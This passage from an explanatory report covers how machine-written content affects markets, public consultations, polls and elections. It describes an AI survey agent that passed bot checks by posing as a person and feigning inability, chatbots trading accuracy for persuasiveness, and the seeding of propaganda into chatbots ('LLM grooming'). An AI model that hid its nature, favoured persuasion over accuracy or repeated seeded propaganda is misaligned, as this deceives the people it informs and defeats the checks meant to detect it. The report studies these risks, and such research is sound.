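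The 2024 figures are probably too low for today's filings. In late 2025, executives at ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said they used AI for first drafts of quarterly and annual reports (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*). ON Semiconductor's finance chief spoke of having AI write whole sections.

### Whether readers learn less

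An Esade study found that risk sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive and less specific to the company. Share prices and trading volumes reacted less to them. Investors might have struggled to spot what was new, or stopped reading closely because they expected nothing new. Alternatively, companies with little to report may have been more willing to leave the drafting to AI, in which case the lack of news would explain the weaker reaction. Deliberate deception seems a less likely explanation. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors tended to use less AI-generated text.

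The investment website Seeking Alpha offers a clearer before-and-after comparison because it first allowed AI-written articles and then banned them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises a study by Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou of about 76,000 Seeking Alpha articles. The AI share rose from 1.6%, roughly what false positives alone would produce, to 13.5%, then fell steeply once the site enforced a ban in 2023. Trading in a company's shares rose by 15.6% in the ten minutes after a human-written article, but by only 8.0% after one written with AI.

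However, AI led contributors to write about companies that others had ignored. The proportion of firms with any coverage rose from about 40% to 47% at the peak, and stocks became somewhat easier to trade. The average AI article was less informative than the average human one but could be better than no coverage. The ban shows that a publisher that controls what appears on its site can reverse a rise in AI text within months, though some authors may simply have learned to evade detectors.

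Professional analysts, by contrast, have too much material. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, examined what happened after the data company FactSet added an AI tool to its platform in December 2023. Compared with other reports, those that cited FactSet then drew on 26% more sources and covered 24% more topics, and more of them came out soon after earnings announcements. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to those in other reports.

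The fall was concentrated among overstretched analysts, such as those in small teams or those who revised several forecasts on the same day. When Xue and colleagues gave the information in the reports to a simple machine-learning program, its forecasts did not get worse. They conclude that the information was good enough but the analysts lacked the attention to process it. But they could see only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether the analyst used the AI tool. The share of reports citing FactSet also nearly doubled, so analysts who had just started citing it may have differed from earlier users.

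If a program performs better than tired analysts, employers have a reason to give it more of the work. In a survey by Substantive Research, 70% of large asset managers expected routine company research to become AI-generated over time. The same firm counted 736 mid-tier analysts who left the market between 2023 and 2026, IPE reports. Banks have cut research budgets for many reasons, so the departures do not prove that AI replaced anyone. They still affect how easily firms could return to relying on human analysts, because mid-tier analysts are the most likely to replace senior ones.

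### Trading programs that think alike

The share of trading done by algorithms is not a useful measure of machine control. The available figures are poor. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a range of 60% to 80%, which it takes from papers published in 2011 and 2014. The category is also too broad, because it includes both programs that decide what to buy and programs that merely split a fund manager's order into smaller pieces. A rise in the second kind would not reduce human control much.

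How similarly the programs behave matters more. A market can absorb mistakes when investors make different ones, but if they all sell for the same reason, there may be nobody left to buy. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* measures how alike the portfolios of 10,957 institutional investors are, on a scale from 0 for no shared holdings to 1 for identical proportions. The average was 0.089 between 2013 and 2016 and 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022, and it reached 0.131 during the COVID-19 crisis.

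Those numbers are weak evidence about AI. Index funds, which hold the same shares by design, also grew over this period, and comparing the two periods cannot separate their effect from AI's. Investors have always tended to move together in a crisis, and the period before late 2016 had no comparable crisis to show how much they did so without AI. The data also end just as ChatGPT appeared.

Experiments with language models give more direct evidence that AI gives different people similar investment advice. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), models recommended overlapping portfolios to clients with different needs. The overlap was greater for the GPT-5.4 family than for the older GPT-4o. Web search made the portfolios better diversified. It also made them more alike for every model except GPT-4o, apparently because searches kept returning the same popular products.

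Models also copy human opinion when they can see it. *Fin-Bias* (2026) had them rate shares from analysts' reports. Commercial models scored in the mid-80s to low 90s on a measure of agreement with the analyst's rating when the report omitted that rating. When the report included it, many models averaged over 90%. If AI increasingly drafts analysts' reports and other AI systems follow them, ten matching recommendations may reflect only one or two independent judgments.

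Using models from several companies might not help. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that in simulated markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. Real markets have rules and human traders that could weaken or strengthen the effect. The finding resembles the shared preference for machine-written text described earlier, which buyers also could not escape by switching assistants. Regulators could test for this similarity by giving every widely used model the same bad news and recording how many sell.

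### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

On 7 April 2025, a false report that Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs sent American share prices soaring. Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power...* (2026) recounts the incident using a CNN timeline. Although the headline is about AI-generated fake news, the article says this incident did not involve AI.

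| When | What happened | How far it was automated |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | On Fox News, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett was asked about a 90-day pause and said that the president would decide | Not at all |
| 10:11 a.m. | A post on X claimed that Trump would pause tariffs | No sign that AI wrote it, but X's software helps decide who sees a post |
| Within minutes | Share prices surged, and similar posts spread | People and trading programs both bought, in unknown proportions |
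| Soon afterwards | CNBC showed the claim in a banner, and Reuters published a version citing CNBC | Editors made these decisions |
| After the surge | The White House denied the report, CNBC relayed the denial, and prices fell back | Officials and journalists made the correction; people and programs sold |
| Later | Reuters updated its stories and issued an advisory | Editors again |

In the first hour of trading, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, swung from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3%. The White House denied the rumour within the hour, which was faster than most corrections but far too late for anyone who had bought near the top. Two days later, Trump did pause most of the new tariffs for 90 days, excluding China, so it was reasonable for traders to have found the rumour plausible.

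The failure was mostly human. A garbled account of an interview gained credibility each time a better-known outlet repeated it, and CNBC's banner gave Reuters a source to cite. A language model monitoring the news could have repeated the error faster, but it could also have checked the claim against a transcript of the interview, which nobody seems to have done in time.

Two earlier shocks were more automated. The flash crash of 2010 involved no false report, and its feedback loop briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 1% and recovered within minutes. Many observers blamed programs that traded on headlines, although human traders could read the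 post too.

Prices recovered quickly in all three cases because people could quickly check the facts. The White House was intact, the president's staff could deny a quotation, and in 2010 buyers could see that sound companies were selling for almost nothing. False information that is harder to check, such as a misleading account of a company's debts, could affect prices for much longer. The recoveries are therefore reassuring about sudden errors but are little evidence of how markets would handle gradual ones.

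### AI forecasters and prediction markets

Forecasts are another kind of economic information that machines now produce. Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, runs a seasonal tournament called the Metaculus Cup. An AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 cup, and reports of the first win by an AI appeared in September 2026. Metaculus scores forecasts over the whole time that a question is open, so a program gains from updating every answer every day, which few people have the patience to do. A win may therefore reflect frequent updating as much as judgment, though the difference matters little to someone who just wants a good forecast.

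In a prediction market, people and bots trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and journalists often quote the price as a probability. Bots can improve these prices by correcting obvious errors. But when a few bots set a price, it can still look like the view of a crowd. If those bots rely on news stories that quote the same price, an error could reinforce itself for a while.

Unlike most of the information in this section, these forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A bot that is often wrong publicly loses money or falls in the rankings. This check is weaker for questions that take decades to resolve and for markets so small that a modest bet can move the price. Researchers could track automation by searching the public trading record of Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, for accounts that trade at all hours or react within seconds. They would miss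 bots that deliberately trade at a human pace.

### Economic indicators to follow

Most of the series below have stopped or were one-off measurements. The share of machine downloads would be the easiest to revive, because the SEC presumably still sees the IP addresses of visitors to its archive. Portfolio similarity is also practical to measure, since large investors must keep disclosing their holdings.

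| Indicator | Latest value | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Machine share of downloads of company filings | 92%, first half of 2017 (Cao and colleagues) | Newer public logs leave out internet addresses |
| AI text in press releases | 24% on Newswire and 16% on PR Newswire, September 2024 (Liang and colleagues) | Two years old, and newer models may be harder to detect |
| AI text in formal disclosures | Up to 4.5% of new content, 2024 (CommPRO) | Second-hand, and from before some companies began drafting whole sections with AI |
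| AI-generated analyst research | No measured share; 70% of large asset managers expect routine research to become AI-generated (IPE) | An expectation with no date attached |
| Trading done by algorithms | 60% to 80% (*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*) | Based on papers from 2011 and 2014, and includes programs that only carry out human decisions |
| Similarity of large investors' portfolios | 0.100 on average, late 2016 to 2022 (*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*) | Ends as ChatGPT appeared and does not separate AI from index funds |
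| Time to correct a false market report | Within the hour, 7 April 2025 | One famous case, with no regular record of others |
| Automated share of prediction-market trading | No reliable value | Outsiders have to infer which accounts are bots |

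## Tracking political information: comments, polls, propaganda and elections

Checks on political information are usually slower and weaker than checks on market reports, which people have a reason to verify because a false one costs somebody money within minutes. Governments learn what citizens want from letters, consultations and polls, while citizens learn about candidates and policies from campaigns, the news and AI assistants. The information governments receive gets less attention but may be easier to corrupt, because an official who receives an email rarely knows whether the sender is a real person.

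### Fake comments before language models

American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they change a rule. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments before repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments, about four in five, were fake (Arbel, 2021).

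Fake comments came from both sides. Today's General Counsel's *Millions Of Fake Comments Tainted 2017 Net Neutrality Battle* (2021) reports that large broadband companies that supported the repeal paid marketing firms more than $4 million, and those firms produced 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. On the other side, a college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

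Sending large numbers of messages was therefore cheap long before language models. Officials can search for thousands of messages with the same wording, but a language model can now word every message differently at almost no extra cost.

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would treat AI-written letters differently from human ones. Student assistants wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write hundreds more. They sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 legislators, choosing at random who got AI-written letters and who got human ones. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the researchers' own account, reports that the reply rate was only two percentage points higher for human letters,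 and that on three issues there was no difference.

Some legislators did notice oddities. One asked why a constituent called Rebecca described herself as a single father, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Models have improved a lot since GPT-3, so the gap in reply rates would probably be no wider today. But a reply is weak evidence of influence, because an office can answer a letter politely without changing its view of what voters want. Susan Lerner of the campaign group Common Cause New York also told Gothamist that legislators now spend more time reaching people on social media than on letters.

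### The Southern California air rules

In the best-documented recent case, the board of a regional regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the district's spokesperson called this number unusually high. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign, partly in a sponsored article.

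The campaign allegedly used people's names without their consent, which is more serious than organised letter-writing, a legal and very old practice. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General* (2026) reports that when the agency's staff contacted a sample of commenters, at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked the attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026).

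Three denials show that something went wrong, but not how often. It is also unclear how much of the text a model wrote, since a company can call its platform "AI-powered" regardless of what the AI does. Planning Magazine writes that the emails swayed the board, but the Los Angeles Times says only that they may have. The vote was close enough that two changed votes would have reversed the result, but this doesn't show that the comments decided it.

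An agency could check such a campaign cheaply by writing to a random sample of commenters. If 300 reply and none denies having sent the comment, the share of false comments among people willing to reply is probably below 1%, because a higher share would usually have produced at least one denial. But people who never commented may ignore the email, or the address may be false, so the agency should publish the number of people it contacted and the number who replied, as well as the number of denials.

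It is better to track whether people consented to the messages sent in their names than whether AI wrote them. The earlier figures on complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggest that people use AI to say what they want to say, and an agency that discarded every AI-written message would silence some of them.

### AI answers in opinion polls

Polls should be harder to flood than comment boxes because the pollster decides who takes part, but many online polls recruit volunteers and pay them a small sum for each survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes such surveys while posing as a person with a given background. It passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. These included logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which ask for something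 that a machine can do easily and most people can't. The agent passed the reverse shibboleth questions by pretending it couldn't answer them.

Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false respondents would have changed the leading candidate in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. For example, if 755 people in a poll of 1,500 favour one candidate and 745 favour the other, adding 11 false supporters of the second candidate puts that candidate ahead.

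But a lead of ten people in 1,500 is well within the poll's margin of error, and a sensible reader would have called the race a tie both before and after the attack. Creating a misleading lead takes more effort. To turn a tie among 1,500 real respondents into a five-point lead, an attacker would need *x* false ones, where:

x / (1,500 + x) = 5%, which gives x ≈ 79

At five cents each, 79 false respondents would cost only about $4. The attacker's main difficulty would be getting 79 accounts past the polling firm's identity checks.

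Survey researchers have disputed how far the experiment applies to real polls. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that language models could pose challenges but argue that Westwood and two follow-up articles overstate the case and treat separate risks as one. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific, which supplies online survey participants, and another used to advise it. Prolific employees also helped write a study that found little sign of chatbots in online survey data so far. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, nonetheless called that study "rigorous" in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*.

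Human fraud may still be the bigger problem. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science), the researcher Litman describes a global trade in survey accounts and reports that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who wanted the payment. This doesn't contradict Westwood's findings, because he showed what an agent can do, while his critics are mostly asking how many agents are taking surveys now. A good agent would leave few traces, so a low count from ordinary detection methods is only mildly reassuring.

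Election polls can be checked against the results. Many polls predicted the Democrats' victory in the American midterms of November 2026, which suggests that false respondents had not badly distorted them. Economic surveys can't be checked this way, because no event reveals how confident consumers were in a given month or what they expected prices to do. The article *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish* warns that AI answers will spread to surveys that companies and government agencies rely on.

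Suppose households expect prices to rise by 4% over the next year, while AI agents answer 2%, the usual target of a central bank. If agents are 5% of the respondents:

average = (0.95 × 4) + (0.05 × 2) = 3.9%

An error of 0.1 points hardly matters in one survey. But if the agents' share rose by five points every year, a central bank would see expectations fall steadily even though households had not changed their minds. Surveys that pick households from a list of addresses are safer, because an agent cannot volunteer for them. A household could still ask an assistant to fill in the form, so statistical offices should keep interviewing a small random group in person and compare their answers with the survey's.

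### Propaganda for machine readers

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites, in dozens of languages, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to an American Sunlight Project estimate cited by the AI Incident Database. Few people seem to read them, and one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

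Publishing so much for so few readers makes more sense if the articles are intended for machines. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk in the hope that language models will learn it in training or find it in a search. This motive is an inference, however, and an operation paid by the article would also publish a great deal that nobody reads.

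Two audits in 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether the tactic works. In March, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about one answer in three, according to Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit. In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok answered 13 questions asked from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025).

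The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. NewsGuard based its questions on stories the network was known to have spread. Some were obscure enough that a search might find little except the network's own pages, a situation researchers call a data void. Alyukov and colleagues asked about a wider range of Kremlin-linked narratives, including some that reputable outlets had covered at length. They concluded that references to the network reflect gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation of the models.

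For example, suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 40% of its answers about obscure stories and 2% of its answers about well-covered ones. An audit in which 80% of the questions are about obscure stories would report a rate of about 32%, while an audit of the same chatbot in which 10% are would report about 6%.

The second audit also included some of NewsGuard's questions. Two of them, on whether Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social and whether Azov fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, produced no references to Pravda sites, according to the appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. That may be partly because NewsGuard had publicised these stories months earlier. Fact-checks had since filled the gap in coverage, and the companies had had time to fix the answers. Publishing an audit's questions can therefore make its results hard to repeat. Future audits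 should keep some questions secret and add new ones each time.

Neither figure measures how likely an ordinary user is to encounter the network's claims, because that depends on how often people ask about them. But data voids, subjects on which searches find few legitimate sources, are a weakness, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also describes hostile states targeting them. The lost-income route described earlier would create more data voids by leaving towns and subjects without reporters, so propaganda would have little competition there. For now, a company can fairly easily block 150 known domains. Blocking the claims would be harder if they reached chatbots through ordinary news sites.

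In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the operatives aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, and some legitimate outlets published them. That is far fewer than Pravda's millions of articles, but each story gains credibility from the outlet that prints it, and a list of blocked domains would not stop them.

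### The warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes a more ambitious threat from groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Such a swarm could join many online communities and make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa are among the paper's 22 authors.

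The article is mainly a projection. Its evidence is that language models write convincing and varied text, agents can operate accounts, and governments already pay for covert campaigns. Separate evidence is needed to show that someone has combined these elements successfully, that platforms would fail to notice, and that the apparent consensus would change many minds.

The campaigns that researchers found before the 2026 midterms looked more old-fashioned. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, used more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts on X and more than 1,000 bots to promote them, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Posting at that volume does not require agents that adapt or plan together. Three China-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles.

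A well-run swarm would be harder to find than these campaigns, so the lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence that none exists. A more convincing sign of a swarm would be a platform finding accounts that had kept consistent personalities for months and changed their arguments together when people pushed back. Platforms hold the login records needed to establish this, which outside researchers mostly lack.

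### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, began counting AI advertisements this election cycle. Its researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for suspicious images, then added up the estimated spending on each advertisement.

| Date of count (2026) | AI advertisements found | Spending on them |
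|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Last weekend before 3 November | Nearly 300 | Over $187 million |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports an increase of more than 3,000 times from 2024, when the equivalent figure was about $50,000. The multiple is large mostly because the starting figure was so small, so the share of total spending is more informative. In May, campaigns for Congress and governorships had spent just under $2 billion (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026), and known AI advertisements accounted for about 1% of that. By early September the share was at most about 3%, because total political advertising had already reached almost $3 billion by 9 August (Wesleyan Media Project,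 *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, 2026). These shares are rough, because the totals may not cover exactly the same races and media.

Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes the count as too low because campaigns can use AI without anyone noticing. But the count also includes the full cost of showing an advertisement even if AI only enhanced part of it, which inflates it. Some of the growth between May and November may also reflect more practice at finding these advertisements.

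By 11 October, only 27% of the advertisements found carried an AI disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The true share is probably lower, because the researchers search for disclaimers, among other things, and so are more likely to find labelled advertisements.

Republican candidates and their supporters paid for most of these advertisements. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, a video made the Democrat James Talarico appear to say things he never said. Both men won, in an election that went heavily to the Democrats.

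The Republicans' losses do not show that the advertisements had no effect. The party faced discontented voters, and without the advertisements it might have lost by more, or by less if the advertisements put people off. The strategists interviewed in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought that the advertisements did not decide the outcome, partly because many were absurd. This is the informed opinion of people who make advertisements for a living, but a campaign could get much better evidence by showing an AI advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional one in others.

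UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) reports that New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggests such advertisements are probably better at mobilising supporters or raising money than at changing voters' choices. If so, polls of undecided voters would miss their main effect.

Concern about deepfakes was more widespread than any demonstrated effect. About 61% of Americans worried that deepfakes had affected the election. The share was 66% among Republicans, whose party had sponsored most of the AI advertisements. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger danger is a slow loss of trust, because fakes let people dismiss real evidence as fake. Election results would not reveal that loss, but researchers could track it by showing people genuine videos each year and recording how many people call them fake.

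### What voters asked chatbots

Only 8% of American adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of these, 71% were checking claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

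A survey by a foundation of American political consultants seems to conflict with this finding. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that one in five voters in the survey planned to use AI to look into a race and that twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. But the first survey covered what adults were doing with chatbots, while the second covered voters' plans and summaries that appear without being requested. Exposure is therefore probably several times more common than deliberate use, and a forecaster who tracked only the first survey's 8% would miss most of it.

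In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots and search features. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

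Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had partly used a programming interface on which some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. The large differences between products suggest that companies could fix many of these errors. Because of these differences, and because some chatbots have far more users than others, an average across the seven products is a poor measure of what most voters saw.

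The two sets of figures give a rough idea of the scale. Pew Research Center found that 40% of those using chatbots for the election asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If each asked one question and got a misleading answer at the average rate:

8% × 40% × 5.9% ≈ 0.2% of adults

That is about one adult in 500. Many would have noticed the error or checked with an official source, so the number who lost a vote is presumably much smaller. Even that smaller number could matter in a very close race, particularly if one product made the same mistake for everyone in a district.

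Voters may not be able to rely on a chatbot to check a suspicious video. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material.

### Whether chatbots recommended candidates

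Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) ran the most realistic test of political advice. Its researchers recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent questions through their accounts, so that the answers could draw on ChatGPT's stored memory of each user. They asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repetition matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so a difference between two single answers could be due to chance. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer's political slant.

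Before the election, ChatGPT's answers leaned somewhat towards each user's own politics, but it named a better match for the user's stated priorities in only 2 of 576 answers. About a week afterwards, it did so in 34 of 616, or 5.5%, according to CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Most of these suggestions favoured Democrats. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards.

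The later questions were in the past tense ("Who should I have voted for?"), which may explain part of the change in advice but is less likely to explain why a source disappeared completely. OpenAI may have removed special election settings after the vote. If so, a company can change how millions of people receive political information in a few days, and outsiders learned of this change only because they repeated their audit.

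Memory had a small effect. Answers with and without it differed by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) more than repeated answers normally do. After the election, answers leaned towards the user's own party by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The results are preliminary, and the AI judges may have the same political blind spots as the model they are judging.

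Campaigns have begun trying to influence chatbots' answers. The left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks how language models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. The right-wing Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," the center's director told *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Xinhua. If the practice spreads, candidates could word their websites for software, as companies already do with their filings.

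### Political indicators to follow

Pew Research Center's question about chatbots is the easiest of these to forecast, because the centre can ask it again in the same words in 2028. The share of fake comments and the rate of misleading answers bear more directly on control, since both concern errors that somebody has to notice and correct, but neither is yet measured regularly.

| Indicator | Latest value | Gap |
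|---|---|---|
| Fake share of comments in a major federal consultation | About 80%, 2017 | Predates language models, and the California case produced only a small check |
| Difference in legislators' replies to human and AI letters | Two percentage points, 2020 | Uses GPT-3 and measures replies, not influence |
| AI respondents in online surveys | No reliable share; an agent passed 99.8% of checks in 2025 (Westwood) | Shows what agents can do, not how many take surveys |
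| Chatbot answers that repeat Kremlin-linked falsehoods | 33% in March 2025 (NewsGuard) or 5% in October 2025 (Alyukov and colleagues) | Different questions and chatbots |
| Spending on known AI political advertisements | Over $187 million, 2026 cycle (Wesleyan Media Project) | An undercount that depends on how hard researchers look |
| AI advertisements with a disclaimer | 27%, to 11 October 2026 (Wesleyan Media Project) | Probably too high, because labelled advertisements are easier to find |
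| Adults using chatbots for election information | 8%, October 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Leaves out people who only see AI search summaries |
| Potentially misleading answers about voting procedures | 5.9%, October 2026 (NPR) | Gives little-used and popular products equal weight |
| ChatGPT answers that name a better-matched candidate | 0.3% before the midterms and 5.5% after (CITP) | Preliminary, with slightly different wording after the vote |

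## Measuring whether machine output changes what people believe

Counts of machine-written pages and chatbot users measure exposure, which can be large without changing anyone's mind. Comparing users with non-users doesn't reveal much about influence either. If people who ask chatbots about immigration favour more of it, the chatbots may have persuaded them, or people who already held that view may use chatbots more.

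### How researchers measure influence

Experimenters get round this problem by deciding at random who talks to the machine. They first ask everyone's opinion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then has a conversation in which a language model argues for a position, while a comparison group does something neutral, such as chatting about an unrelated subject. Afterwards everyone answers the same question again. Suppose agreement with a policy rises from 50 to 62 in the first group and from 50 to 52 in the comparison group, perhaps because answering the question made people think about it:

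effect = 62 − 52 = 10 points

An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. The effect may also fade within days, so the better studies question the same people again weeks later.

Asking people how persuasive they found a message is no substitute for measuring whether it changed their attitudes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that the two rarely correlate. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on these ratings when it assessed the risks of its o1 model.

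### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

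Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The training companies do after building the basic model mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, and had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised a small, freely available model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A foreign government or an extremist group therefore wouldn't need a large AI company's cooperation to get a persuasive chatbot.

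Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

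The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of good ones. This is a mild version of Christiano's 2019 argument that trial and error would favour persuading people over informing them. Selecting replies for their predicted effect on opinion made the freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

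### Trials around real elections

People probably hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change these views. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but the two measures are not directly comparable.

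The researchers ran similar trials before elections in Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts, a chatbot moved opinion on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than ten points, presumably because fewer voters had made up their minds. In the American presidential trial, the effects were larger among people who initially opposed the candidate, although existing supporters had less room to move.

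These trials used real candidates and campaigns, but the researchers arranged the conversations. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside a trial, some voters would end such a conversation at once, while others might be less guarded with an assistant that seemed to have no agenda.

### AI against expert persuaders

A persuasive chatbot would matter less if a skilled person could do just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader. People recruited online exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was human. One group of persuaders consisted of elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They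 chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

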